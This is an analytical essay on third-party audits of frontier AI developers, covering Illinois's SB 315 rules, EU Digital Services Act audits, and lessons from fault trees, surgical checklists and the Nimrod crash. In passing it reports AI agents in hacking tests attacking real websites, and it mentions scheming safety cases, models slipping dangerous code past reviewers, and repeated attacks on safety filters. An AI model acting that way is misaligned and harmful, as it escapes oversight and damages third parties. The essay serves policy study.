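An Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results.

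These rules would stop a developer from using its own subsidiary, hiring a firm that owns its shares, or offering a bonus for a favorable report. They leave several other conflicts open:

- The developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year.
- The auditor may earn most of its income from one developer, or sell it consulting services as well.
- Staff can move between the two companies without a waiting period.
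- The ban on financial interests refers to the audit firm. Staff conflicts must appear in the report, but the Act does not expressly forbid an individual auditor from owning the developer's shares.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might interpret it broadly enough to cover some of these arrangements.

Letting the developer choose its auditor can bias the verdict even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each firm has a 30% chance of judging a doubtful record "substantially compliant". A developer that sounded out three firms would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one that would give that verdict (1 − 0.7³), if the firms judged independently. It could then hire that firm without making any improper payment.

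Brundage and colleagues would go further than Illinois. They want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client, and note that other fields often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, though such a cap may be impractical for frontier AI, which has few clients. They also recommend waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and developer, and a ban on lead auditors directly owning shares in the company they audit. At AAL-3, they say, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. An Illinois audit paid for by the developer therefore could not reach AAL-3, however much access the auditor had.

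Alternatively, the state could charge developers a fee and appoint the auditor itself. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, but using that money for audits would probably require a new law. The state would also have to be good at choosing auditors.

### Whether qualified auditors and standards exist

The competence rule was a late addition. The first version of the audit requirement, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (11 May 2026), required auditors only to follow "best practices" and did not cover competence, financial interests or payment. Two days later, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, told a committee that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, according to CNHI.

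He was right about that version. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, added the rules on competence and money, required "generally accepted auditing standards", and delayed the start of audits from 2027 to 2028. Curran's neighbor would now need experience of employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. But nobody licenses auditors or checks their qualifications beforehand. The attorney general could perhaps argue afterwards that an audit by an unqualified person did not count.

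Some changes strengthened the audit, but one allowed developers to withhold more of the auditor's report from state officials. The first version permitted only the redactions that federal law required. The second also let developers remove trade secrets and other sensitive material. CNHI reports that the amendments followed requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, one of the companies the law is likely to cover.

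The changes did not satisfy the industry groups. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), testimony from a technology trade association, called compliance impossible because companies could not hire "non-existent auditors" to apply "non-existent standards". Another trade association, CCIA (2026), asked the governor to veto the bill and, as Virginia was doing, first study whether credible auditors existed.

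NetChoice's testimony criticised a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and a definition of risks to children, but neither is in the law as passed. Its question about what counts as "meaningful" human oversight is still a good one, because that phrase is in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

In response to concerns about the supply of auditors, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, pointed to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms, according to Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026). Another supporter, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replied in *Show Your Work* (2026) that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit is fairly modest because it checks compliance and does not judge whether the safeguards are adequate.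 The center also expected the law to encourage the development of the missing standards.

Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favor audits, agree that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria. The closest thing they mention is AEF-1, a first set of standards for frontier AI evaluations, covering matters such as independence, access and conflicts of interest. The general principles of "generally accepted auditing standards" in US financial auditing, such as planning the work and keeping sufficient evidence, would also apply to AI, but they would not help an auditor decide whether a company's test for biological weapons risks was any good.

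Much of the Illinois audit does not require that decision, however. An auditor can check whether the company published its framework, whether the right people approved a release, and whether the promised tests took place. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for this kind of compliance audit. The objection would be much more persuasive against a law that required auditors to certify models as safe.

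The people needed for this work exist, but rarely in one firm. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), two founders of an AI assurance company, argue in *Column* that accounting firms know how to check an organisation against its stated controls but have not yet added frontier AI expertise to that work. Evaluation labs have the expertise but mostly test models, and many have research relationships with the developers. The column describes such relationships as the one arrangement the statute forbids. That overstates the rule, which bans financial interests, so unpaid joint research would probably be allowed.

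An accounting firm could lead an audit and hire an evaluation lab for the technical parts. The competence rule seems written with this in mind, since it counts experience in contracting with experts. The state's emergency management agency could also publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, as the NYU center suggests. The guidance would help most if it came out well before 2028, while firms are still designing their methods.

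### Designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues identify six choices in designing a review of whether a company follows its own framework, and suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each. The table compares the two extremes with the Illinois audit. (The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.)

| Choice | Minimalist | Comprehensive | Illinois |
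|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with subject experts | Any competent firm without a financial interest |
| What they see | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code | All materials "reasonably necessary" |
| How they assess compliance | Against the framework as written | Against a detailed list of controls | Up to the auditor, within general standards |
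| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | A public summary, with detailed results for key stakeholders | A public summary and the redacted report |
| What follows a bad result | No delay to the company's plans | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in key areas | No required delay |
| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every year |

Illinois goes further than the comprehensive approach on publication, because the public gets a redacted copy of the full report. The consequences for the company match those in the minimalist approach. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company has broken its framework, but the company can release its next model while the auditor's concerns are unresolved.

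The choice of assessment method matters most when a framework is vague. If a framework promises "appropriate" testing before release, a reviewer who applies that wording directly has to decide what is appropriate. A reviewer who first turns the promise into controls might look for a written test plan, a named person who approved it, and results dated before the release. Reviewers are more likely to agree on whether these controls are met, but the company could meet all three with a poor test. A third option is to rate the maturity of each process, such as how consistently the company tests. This would show improvement from year to year, but the ratings would be more subjective.

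A review can also improve compliance before the auditor finds anything. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and note that staff may tell an outsider about problems they have not reported to senior management. But some employees may censor themselves, particularly if a manager sits in on the interview.

A company can also do some of this checking itself. Jonas Schuett, one of Homewood's co-authors, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers need a permanent team that reports to the board instead of senior management. The team would look for weaknesses in the company's risk management and take reports from whistleblowers. It would be there all year, whereas an outside auditor might visit for a few weeks. But its members would still work for the company, and Brundage and colleagues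 consider such teams too dependent to provide credible assurance on their own. An outside auditor could use the team's records to decide where to look, then repeat some of its checks.

### Private firms and public bodies

Governments could also audit developers directly. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out which audits suit public bodies and which suit private firms. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits that need access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and the companies' claims are costly to verify. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance and security audits, which are common in other industries, and tests that need only a model's outputs. Public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for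 their share of the work, as they do in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

Public auditors avoid the payment problem because they do not need the developer to hire them again. They can also use secret information that a government would never share with an accounting firm. An auditor may need such information to judge, for example, whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. They still think governments will probably have to take part at AAL-4. Public bodies can also come under political pressure, and a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed might not judge them neutrally.

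Dividing the work roughly as Stein and colleagues propose seems sensible for the risks that laws now list. A private auditor could check the company's procedures for every listed risk, and a public body could test the most dangerous capabilities. Illinois has only the private audit. Its emergency management agency will receive redacted audit reports, but the Act does not require it to test models.

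### How long a verdict should stand

The finding "the company followed its framework during 2028" is about the past, so a new model in 2029 would not make it wrong, though it could still turn out to be wrong for other reasons. The finding "this model's safeguards are adequate" can become out of date the day after the auditor signs it. The Illinois audit mainly produces findings about the past, so an annual schedule suits it fairly well, but those findings do not certify whichever model the company is selling when someone reads the report.

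Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each part of a company as often as it changes. An auditor could examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major training run, release or serious incident when it happens, and use automated monitoring for things that can change daily, such as filters and tool access. The auditor would list the conditions each verdict depends on, and the verdict would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed.

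A fixed period works badly because changes to the system can invalidate the auditor's conclusion. If a developer changes a system twice a month and each change has a 5% chance of invalidating the conclusion, the chance that it still holds is about 74% after three months (0.95⁶) and 29% after a year (0.95²⁴).

For a verdict about a particular model, an auditor could reasonably list these events as cancelling it until someone has checked again:

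- The developer retrains the model in a way that could add dangerous abilities.
- The developer gives the model new tools, memory or permissions.
- The developer weakens or removes a safeguard that the argument relies on.
- A serious incident contradicts a claim in the safety case.
- The auditor learns that the developer withheld important evidence.

A final date would still be useful, because outsiders can learn new ways to misuse a model that has not changed. The four-month limit in Google DeepMind's scheming safety case is one possible template.

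It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to cancel the verdict, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a threshold. If every small update cancelled it, the developer would never have a valid verdict, or might delay security fixes to keep one. If only a new model name counted, the developer could make large changes under the old name. An auditor could agree in advance on a short set of tests to run after each update, and do a full review only if the results moved by more than a set amount.

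### How much developers use outside audits

Before 2026, few developers had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they followed their own frameworks. Homewood and colleagues named two, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, among the 12 companies with published frameworks in May 2025. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and products. Developers that gave more access usually did so under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and the public sometimes did not learn who the evaluator was.

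Pressure grew in 2026 after AI agents undergoing hacking tests attacked real business and government websites. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to having independent third-party auditors evaluate their models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Because the commitment is about models, a company could meet it by commissioning an AAL-1 test of each release, without letting anyone examine its internal systems or decision-making.

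Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised a "giant loophole" in a White House AI deal that involves independent assessments, and asked who would audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who can do the work, but Curran had raised much the same problem in Illinois six months earlier.

California has started to address it. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for an adequate audit, and whether to require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Permanent evaluators with wide access would be a step towards AAL-3. But they would spend every day with the people they were assessing,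 so who employs and pays them would matter even more than it does for an auditor who visits once a year.

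## How audits against a legal list of risks have worked for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lists risks that very large online platforms and search engines must assess. The companies pay auditors to report on the results every year. Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, and the third round is coming out now. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Erkul Dayanc's *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI, a frontier AI developer, has until the end of December to meet the extra duties this brings.

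### The list and the audit duty

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each of them to assess its systemic risks at least once a year, under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being.

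The company must also consider how its recommender systems (which choose what each user sees), content moderation, advertising and use of data affect these risks. It must keep the supporting documents. Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks.

Under Article 37, the company must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has complied with these and many other duties. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes. The company then responds in an "audit implementation report".

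The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how to do the audits. Auditors must give "reasonable assurance", the high but not absolute level of confidence that financial auditors give about company accounts. For each duty, they give an opinion that is positive (the company complied), positive with comments (it complied but should improve something) or negative. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

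On risk assessment, the regulation requires the auditor to analyze whether the company "diligently" identified and assessed its risks, and whether its measures against them are effective. On paper, this is much closer to reviewing a safety case than the Illinois audit is, since that audit concerns compliance and internal controls.

### The opinions so far

The first round of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits covered 19 services. EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Figures for the first two rounds come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG has an interest in the audit system looking good, but its figures are the most complete available.

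| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Positive opinions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The improvement is hard to interpret because the second round included four services that were new to the audits, and because the percentages for individual duties leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor reaches no conclusion on duties that previously received a negative one, the service will appear to improve.

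The overall opinions are even less informative, because one failure out of dozens of duties makes them negative. X, formerly Twitter, got a negative overall opinion in 2025 even though its auditor gave no negative opinion on any individual duty. The auditor could not reach a conclusion on ten of the duties.

Auditors were much readier to fail platforms on precise duties than on broad ones. In 2025, 43% of reports had a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they had reported, and how to challenge the decision. The risk duties looked quite different:

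| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the service's design affects them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Keeping documents was the only one of these duties that most services passed without comment, and it is also the easiest to check. On the others, auditors mostly asked for better paperwork. For example, a platform must assess its risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Albert found that the first-round auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. To say that a particular launch needed an assessment, the auditors would have had to decide what counts as critical.

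The audits may still have helped. In the first round, half of the services received comments on their risk assessments, often because they had no formal process for assessing risk. By the second round, most had a general framework in place, according to KPMG.

Not all of the third-round reports are out. In those published by 1 December, many auditors again declined to judge matters under investigation (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Deloitte excluded seven potential risks from its audit of the online shop Shein because they were under investigation.

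### Two audits of X

X's first auditor was FTI Consulting, which is not one of the big accountancies. The Commission was already investigating how X managed its systemic risks, but FTI still gave opinions on X's duties in that area, and two of those opinions were negative.

FTI rarely stated its criteria outright, but readers can often infer them. It used readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were clear, and it disclosed the benchmark. It also checked whether X's risk assessment analysed each design factor that Article 34 names, and found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

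FTI also questioned X's reasoning about its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline content online but limits how widely it spreads. X counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected X to consider that leaving the content up could also increase risk. Auditors should raise this kind of doubt when they review an argument, and would miss it if they only checked coverage.

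FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had kept its supporting documents, because it could not verify that they existed.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. These reasons have some force where the law is vague, but they are much weaker for the missing assessment of data practices, which Article 34 specifically lists.

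X then hired a new auditor, BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) states that X is responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks". BDO gave no conclusion on ten duties that the Commission was investigating, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It said it had not seen the reasons or criteria behind the investigation, so it could not identify everything that might affect X's compliance. It gave a favorable opinion on document-keeping.

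The main visible change in X's second audit was that a different auditor conducted it. X may have fixed the problems that FTI found, but the second audit doesn't show whether it did.

Some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors, and a change is not improper in itself. Albert found that only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audited AliExpress in 2024 and FTI was its auditor by 2026, so companies do not always move to a more lenient firm.

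### Criticisms and replies

The most basic criticism is that auditors let platforms decide what the law means. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's criteria for Facebook were mostly copied from the text of the law, with Meta's own definitions added where it had any. For instance, Meta interpreted a duty to decide complaints "without undue delay" as a 72-hour limit, and defined users who "frequently" post illegal content as those who had done so at least seven times in a year. EY's contract stated that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

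An auditor can easily check a 72-hour limit, but the result shows only whether Meta met its own standard. A company with a laxer definition would pass more easily.

Auditors can reply that the delegated regulation requires them to base their criteria on information from the company, including its benchmarks. Holznagel reads this as covering how compliance is measured, not what the law means, and accepts that auditors who interpreted the law themselves would disagree more often. The audit firm KPMG complained in its *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) that many of the benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to audit.

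Disagreement between auditors is also easy to miss when every platform passes. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the duty to let users declare that a post is advertising. All eight audit reports found compliance, although the auditors apparently understood the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

Critics also object that auditors check procedure instead of substance. When EY audited YouTube's risk assessment, it inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons for each score. Holznagel saw no sign that EY had questioned the criteria or made its own estimate of any risk. EY also declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms can contain biases and may not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. The possibility that an algorithm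 may not work as intended is a reason for auditors to test it, but the regulation requires such tests only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts".

*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses more substantive methods, including sampling and legal analysis of content. An auditor could, for example, take a random sample of posts, have lawyers judge which are illegal, and compare the result with the platform's own estimate.

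The dispute over how to audit duties that the Commission is investigating may matter most. In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to give no conclusion in many cases under investigation, because the Commission may have important evidence that the auditors have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to omit these conclusions, and points out that Facebook had cooperated fully, according to EY.

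The auditors' argument seems too broad. An auditor never sees all the evidence, but an opinion can state what evidence it rests on. An auditor can also reach a conclusion during an investigation, as FTI did in its audit of X.

By December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice. It opened an evaluation of the whole DSA on 4 December 2026, where critics can raise the practice, but it does not expect to finish until November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

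### Comparing the opinions with the Commission's findings

The Commission has since reached decisions or preliminary findings on several of the same companies.

| Service | Audit opinion on the main risk duties | Later Commission finding |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | No conclusion (2024) | Fined €550 million in July 2026 for poor assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products |
| TikTok | No conclusion (2024) | Preliminary finding in November 2026 that it had not done enough about the mental health risks of its video feed |
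| Facebook and Instagram | No conclusion (2024) | Preliminary finding in December 2026 that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam ads |
| X | Partly negative (2024), no conclusion (2025) | Fined €120 million in December 2025 for transparency breaches, with the risk duties still under investigation |
| Temu | No published audit by December 2025 | Fined €200 million in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment |

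The Commission did not contradict the auditors in these cases, mainly because they had given few opinions it could contradict. They withheld their opinions because the Commission was investigating, so the table cannot be used to estimate how often auditors wrongly pass a platform. A fairer test would use platforms that passed an audit before any investigation began.

An auditor should have been able to see some of the problems that the Commission found. Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys* (2026). AliExpress measured its moderation with a single number that did not properly show whether illegal products were kept off the site or came back in a similar form, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation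 failures leave users at risk* (2026). Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that Meta's risk from scam ads had stayed largely unchanged across four annual assessments, which anyone comparing the four reports could have noticed and questioned.

For the Temu case, the Commission also collected its own evidence by having an independent organisation buy products from the site and test them. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that a very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests.

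The companies dispute much of this. Temu said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. AliExpress called its fine disproportionate (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026). TikTok said some of the Commission's statements were fundamentally wrong (dpa-AFX, *TikTok gefährdet mentale Gesundheit*, 2026).

In the second round, no service received a negative opinion on the duties to explain its recommender system and offer an alternative to it. This is compatible with the finding against TikTok, because a company can accurately explain a feed that harms people. But a reader who saw only this result might easily think the feeds were safe.

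### What carries over to frontier AI

Vague criteria will probably be a problem for AI audits too, but official guidance can help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children online in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir report that most platforms now compare their measures with these guidelines. FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking the age of all its visitors and gave it a negative opinion on protecting children for the second year in a row. This evidence supports the NYU Stern center's suggestion that Illinois publish guidance for its AI audits.

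AI laws should also say what auditors must do during an investigation. If the Illinois attorney general investigated a developer's framework, an auditor could use BDO's argument to avoid giving an opinion on the framework. The law could require auditors to give an opinion based on whatever evidence they have. It could also require a new auditor to report what became of each problem the previous auditor found, so that a developer could not hide a bad finding by changing firms.

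The first round of platform audits covered about as many companies as AI audits are expected to. The 19 services audited belonged to 13 organisations, because Google, Meta and Microsoft each run several, and the EU's AI Code was written with 5 to 15 companies in mind. A few large audit firms could therefore come to dominate AI audits, as they have dominated platform audits, and set the customs that everyone else follows.

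Harm from platforms is far easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. If an auditor bought 300 chargers at random from a platform and none were faulty, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the chargers on sale there were faulty (because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05). To show by observation, with the same confidence, that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million per year, an auditor would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe. Auditors of AI systems therefore have to rely on arguments and indirect tests.

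They could still test safeguards much as the Commission's shoppers tested chargers, by sending disguised requests for weapons help to a public model. But the results would have to meet a stricter standard. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable for some consumer products, but an attacker who made 300 independent attempts against a filter that failed 1% of the time would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

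The DSA also relies on correcting mistakes after harm occurs. The Commission took 19 months from opening its case against Temu to fining it, and people could buy unsafe chargers in the meantime. Regulators can learn from such harms and tell auditors what to look for next year. With a catastrophic risk, there may be no earlier cases to learn from. BDO warns in its report on X that a risk assessment based on known risks and expert judgement may not account for unprecedented events, which are a large part of what AI safety cases are supposed to address.

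## What list-based audits miss

An auditor may need to notice a danger before any legislator has listed it. Working from a list can make this harder, because people tend to underrate whatever the list leaves out, even when they know it is incomplete.

### Causes left off the diagram

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, grouped into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when some branches are missing, using the example of a car that won't start. A later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), repeats the main figures.

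The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The researchers showed it to 93 people. Two smaller groups saw trees without three of the named branches. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Each person then imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many delays each branch caused.

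People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of delays to "other" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. People whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "other", but they attributed 14%.

| Who saw a pruned tree | Missing branches | Share due to "other" | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
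| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and the researchers compared them with 13 others who had seen the full tree. The mechanics gave "other" about half of what it should have received, while the students gave it about a third. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who know more about a subject still make this kind of error, but a smaller one.

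People shifted most of the missing share to the branches they could see, raising their estimates for the battery, for instance, from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This second result is more worrying for safety cases, because a board that reads four thorough chapters on four listed risks may conclude that little risk remains, although it has read nothing about the unlisted ones.

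The way a list divides risks can also distort judgement. *Fault Trees* found that people thought a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. A safety case with three chapters on cyberattacks and one on loss of control might therefore make cyberattacks seem the larger risk.

These groups were small, and they were estimating shares rather than searching for gaps. An auditor paid to find omissions would probably do better than a student filling in a form. But experience from engineering suggests that omissions are a serious problem for professionals too. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that all accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard, and none from a failure to check that the system met those requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system pushed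 the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor, a fault that the safety requirements had not dealt with.

Adding an item called "other" to a legal list would not be enough, since every tree in the experiment had one. A better remedy is to ask a few people who have not seen the list to write down how the system could cause harm, then compare their answers with the list. The auditor also needs permission to follow up on the findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard audit process that still lets auditors adjust the scope as issues emerge.

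### The surgical checklist

Even a good list may have little effect if people adopt it only on paper. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. Some are simple, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Ontario later pressed its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists by making them report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals there (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

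| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 215,700 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

Deaths nearly halved in the eight hospitals, while the small fall in Ontario could have been due to chance. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range rules out an improvement as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but the checklist may still have helped in Ontario.

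The best-known explanation, from an editorial published with the study by the surgeon and patient safety researcher Lucian Leape, is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using checklists in nearly all operations. In the 2009 study, observers recorded whether teams carried out six basic safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to only 57%. Although the 2009 programme had better results, its compliance figure was lower than Ontario's, probably because observers were watching what the teams did.

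There are other explanations. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, and three months may be too short for a team to change its habits. The 2009 study had no comparison group, so some of its improvement may have had other causes, including the presence of observers. A later study in South Carolina gives some support to Leape's view. Deaths after surgery fell in the 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme but not in the others, though hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may be better run anyway.

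The Illinois audit could easily produce results like Ontario's. A developer that must have a risk assessment before every release will have one, just as most online platforms had a formal process by their second audit. To find out whether the assessments affect decisions, an auditor could attend a release meeting and ask for examples of releases that the company delayed or changed because of an assessment. If 20 assessments in a row changed nothing, the models may all have been safe, but the auditor should examine much more closely how staff use the assessments.

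### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence only a few years before the crash. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash. He blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

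BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards in its analysis "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer, the ministry, the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly, which made the safety case look more reliable than it was.

A list did not cause this failure. The hazard log recorded the status of each hazard, so an auditor who read the entries would have seen that most were unresolved and, in a coverage check, would have counted them as "only mentioned". An auditor who confirmed only that a long hazard log existed would have approved it.

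In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that engineers who must show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favor. She argues that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. For an AI model, an analyst would start with a question such as "How could this model get dangerous code past our reviewers?" instead of collecting dangerous-capability tests that the model failed.

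The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case worked in much this way, and found routes to harm that the case had not ruled out. But someone determined to show that a system is unsafe can nearly always imagine how it might cause harm, so this method does not tell a decision-maker when to approve a system. It works best as one part of an audit. The auditor could reserve a fixed share of the time for attacking the case, then report which attempts worked and which failed. A record of serious attempts that failed is better evidence of safety than an untested case.

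Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand. He also recommended calling them "risk cases", which would remind the writers to look for risks.

### Gaming the criteria

Staff at BAE Systems had little reason to study the auditor's criteria, because almost nobody applied any. Once auditors do apply criteria, developers will work towards them. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target. For example, careful developers may happen to write long lists of what they don't know about their models, so an auditor could treat a long list as a sign of care. But if auditors give credit for length, every developer will write a long list, and length will no longer distinguish the careful ones.

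Even an honest safety team with two weeks left before a release will naturally prioritize the work that the auditor will check.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives an example of how easily papers can meet a loose criterion. Nine of ten AI alignment papers in a pilot study included some substantive discussion of their limitations. But all eight papers in a separate sample scored zero on a stricter criterion, which required a structured record of assumptions, unknowns and remaining risk. None of the ten pilot papers cited an independent check of its main claim. The samples are small, and one person coded the pilot.

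Navaie proposes a code of conduct for safety research with seven mechanisms against gaming:

- random checks of the files behind accepted work
- independent verification of important claims, chosen by lottery
- digital fingerprints of files, so that others can detect later changes
- a public channel for reporting errors
- a public log of what the researchers withheld and why
- a minimum set of facts that every report of adversarial testing must contain
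- disclosure of any special access that an outside checker would not have.

The code covers research claims, not company audits, but most of these mechanisms would transfer easily. For instance, digital fingerprints would help an auditor confirm that it received the same test files the company used.

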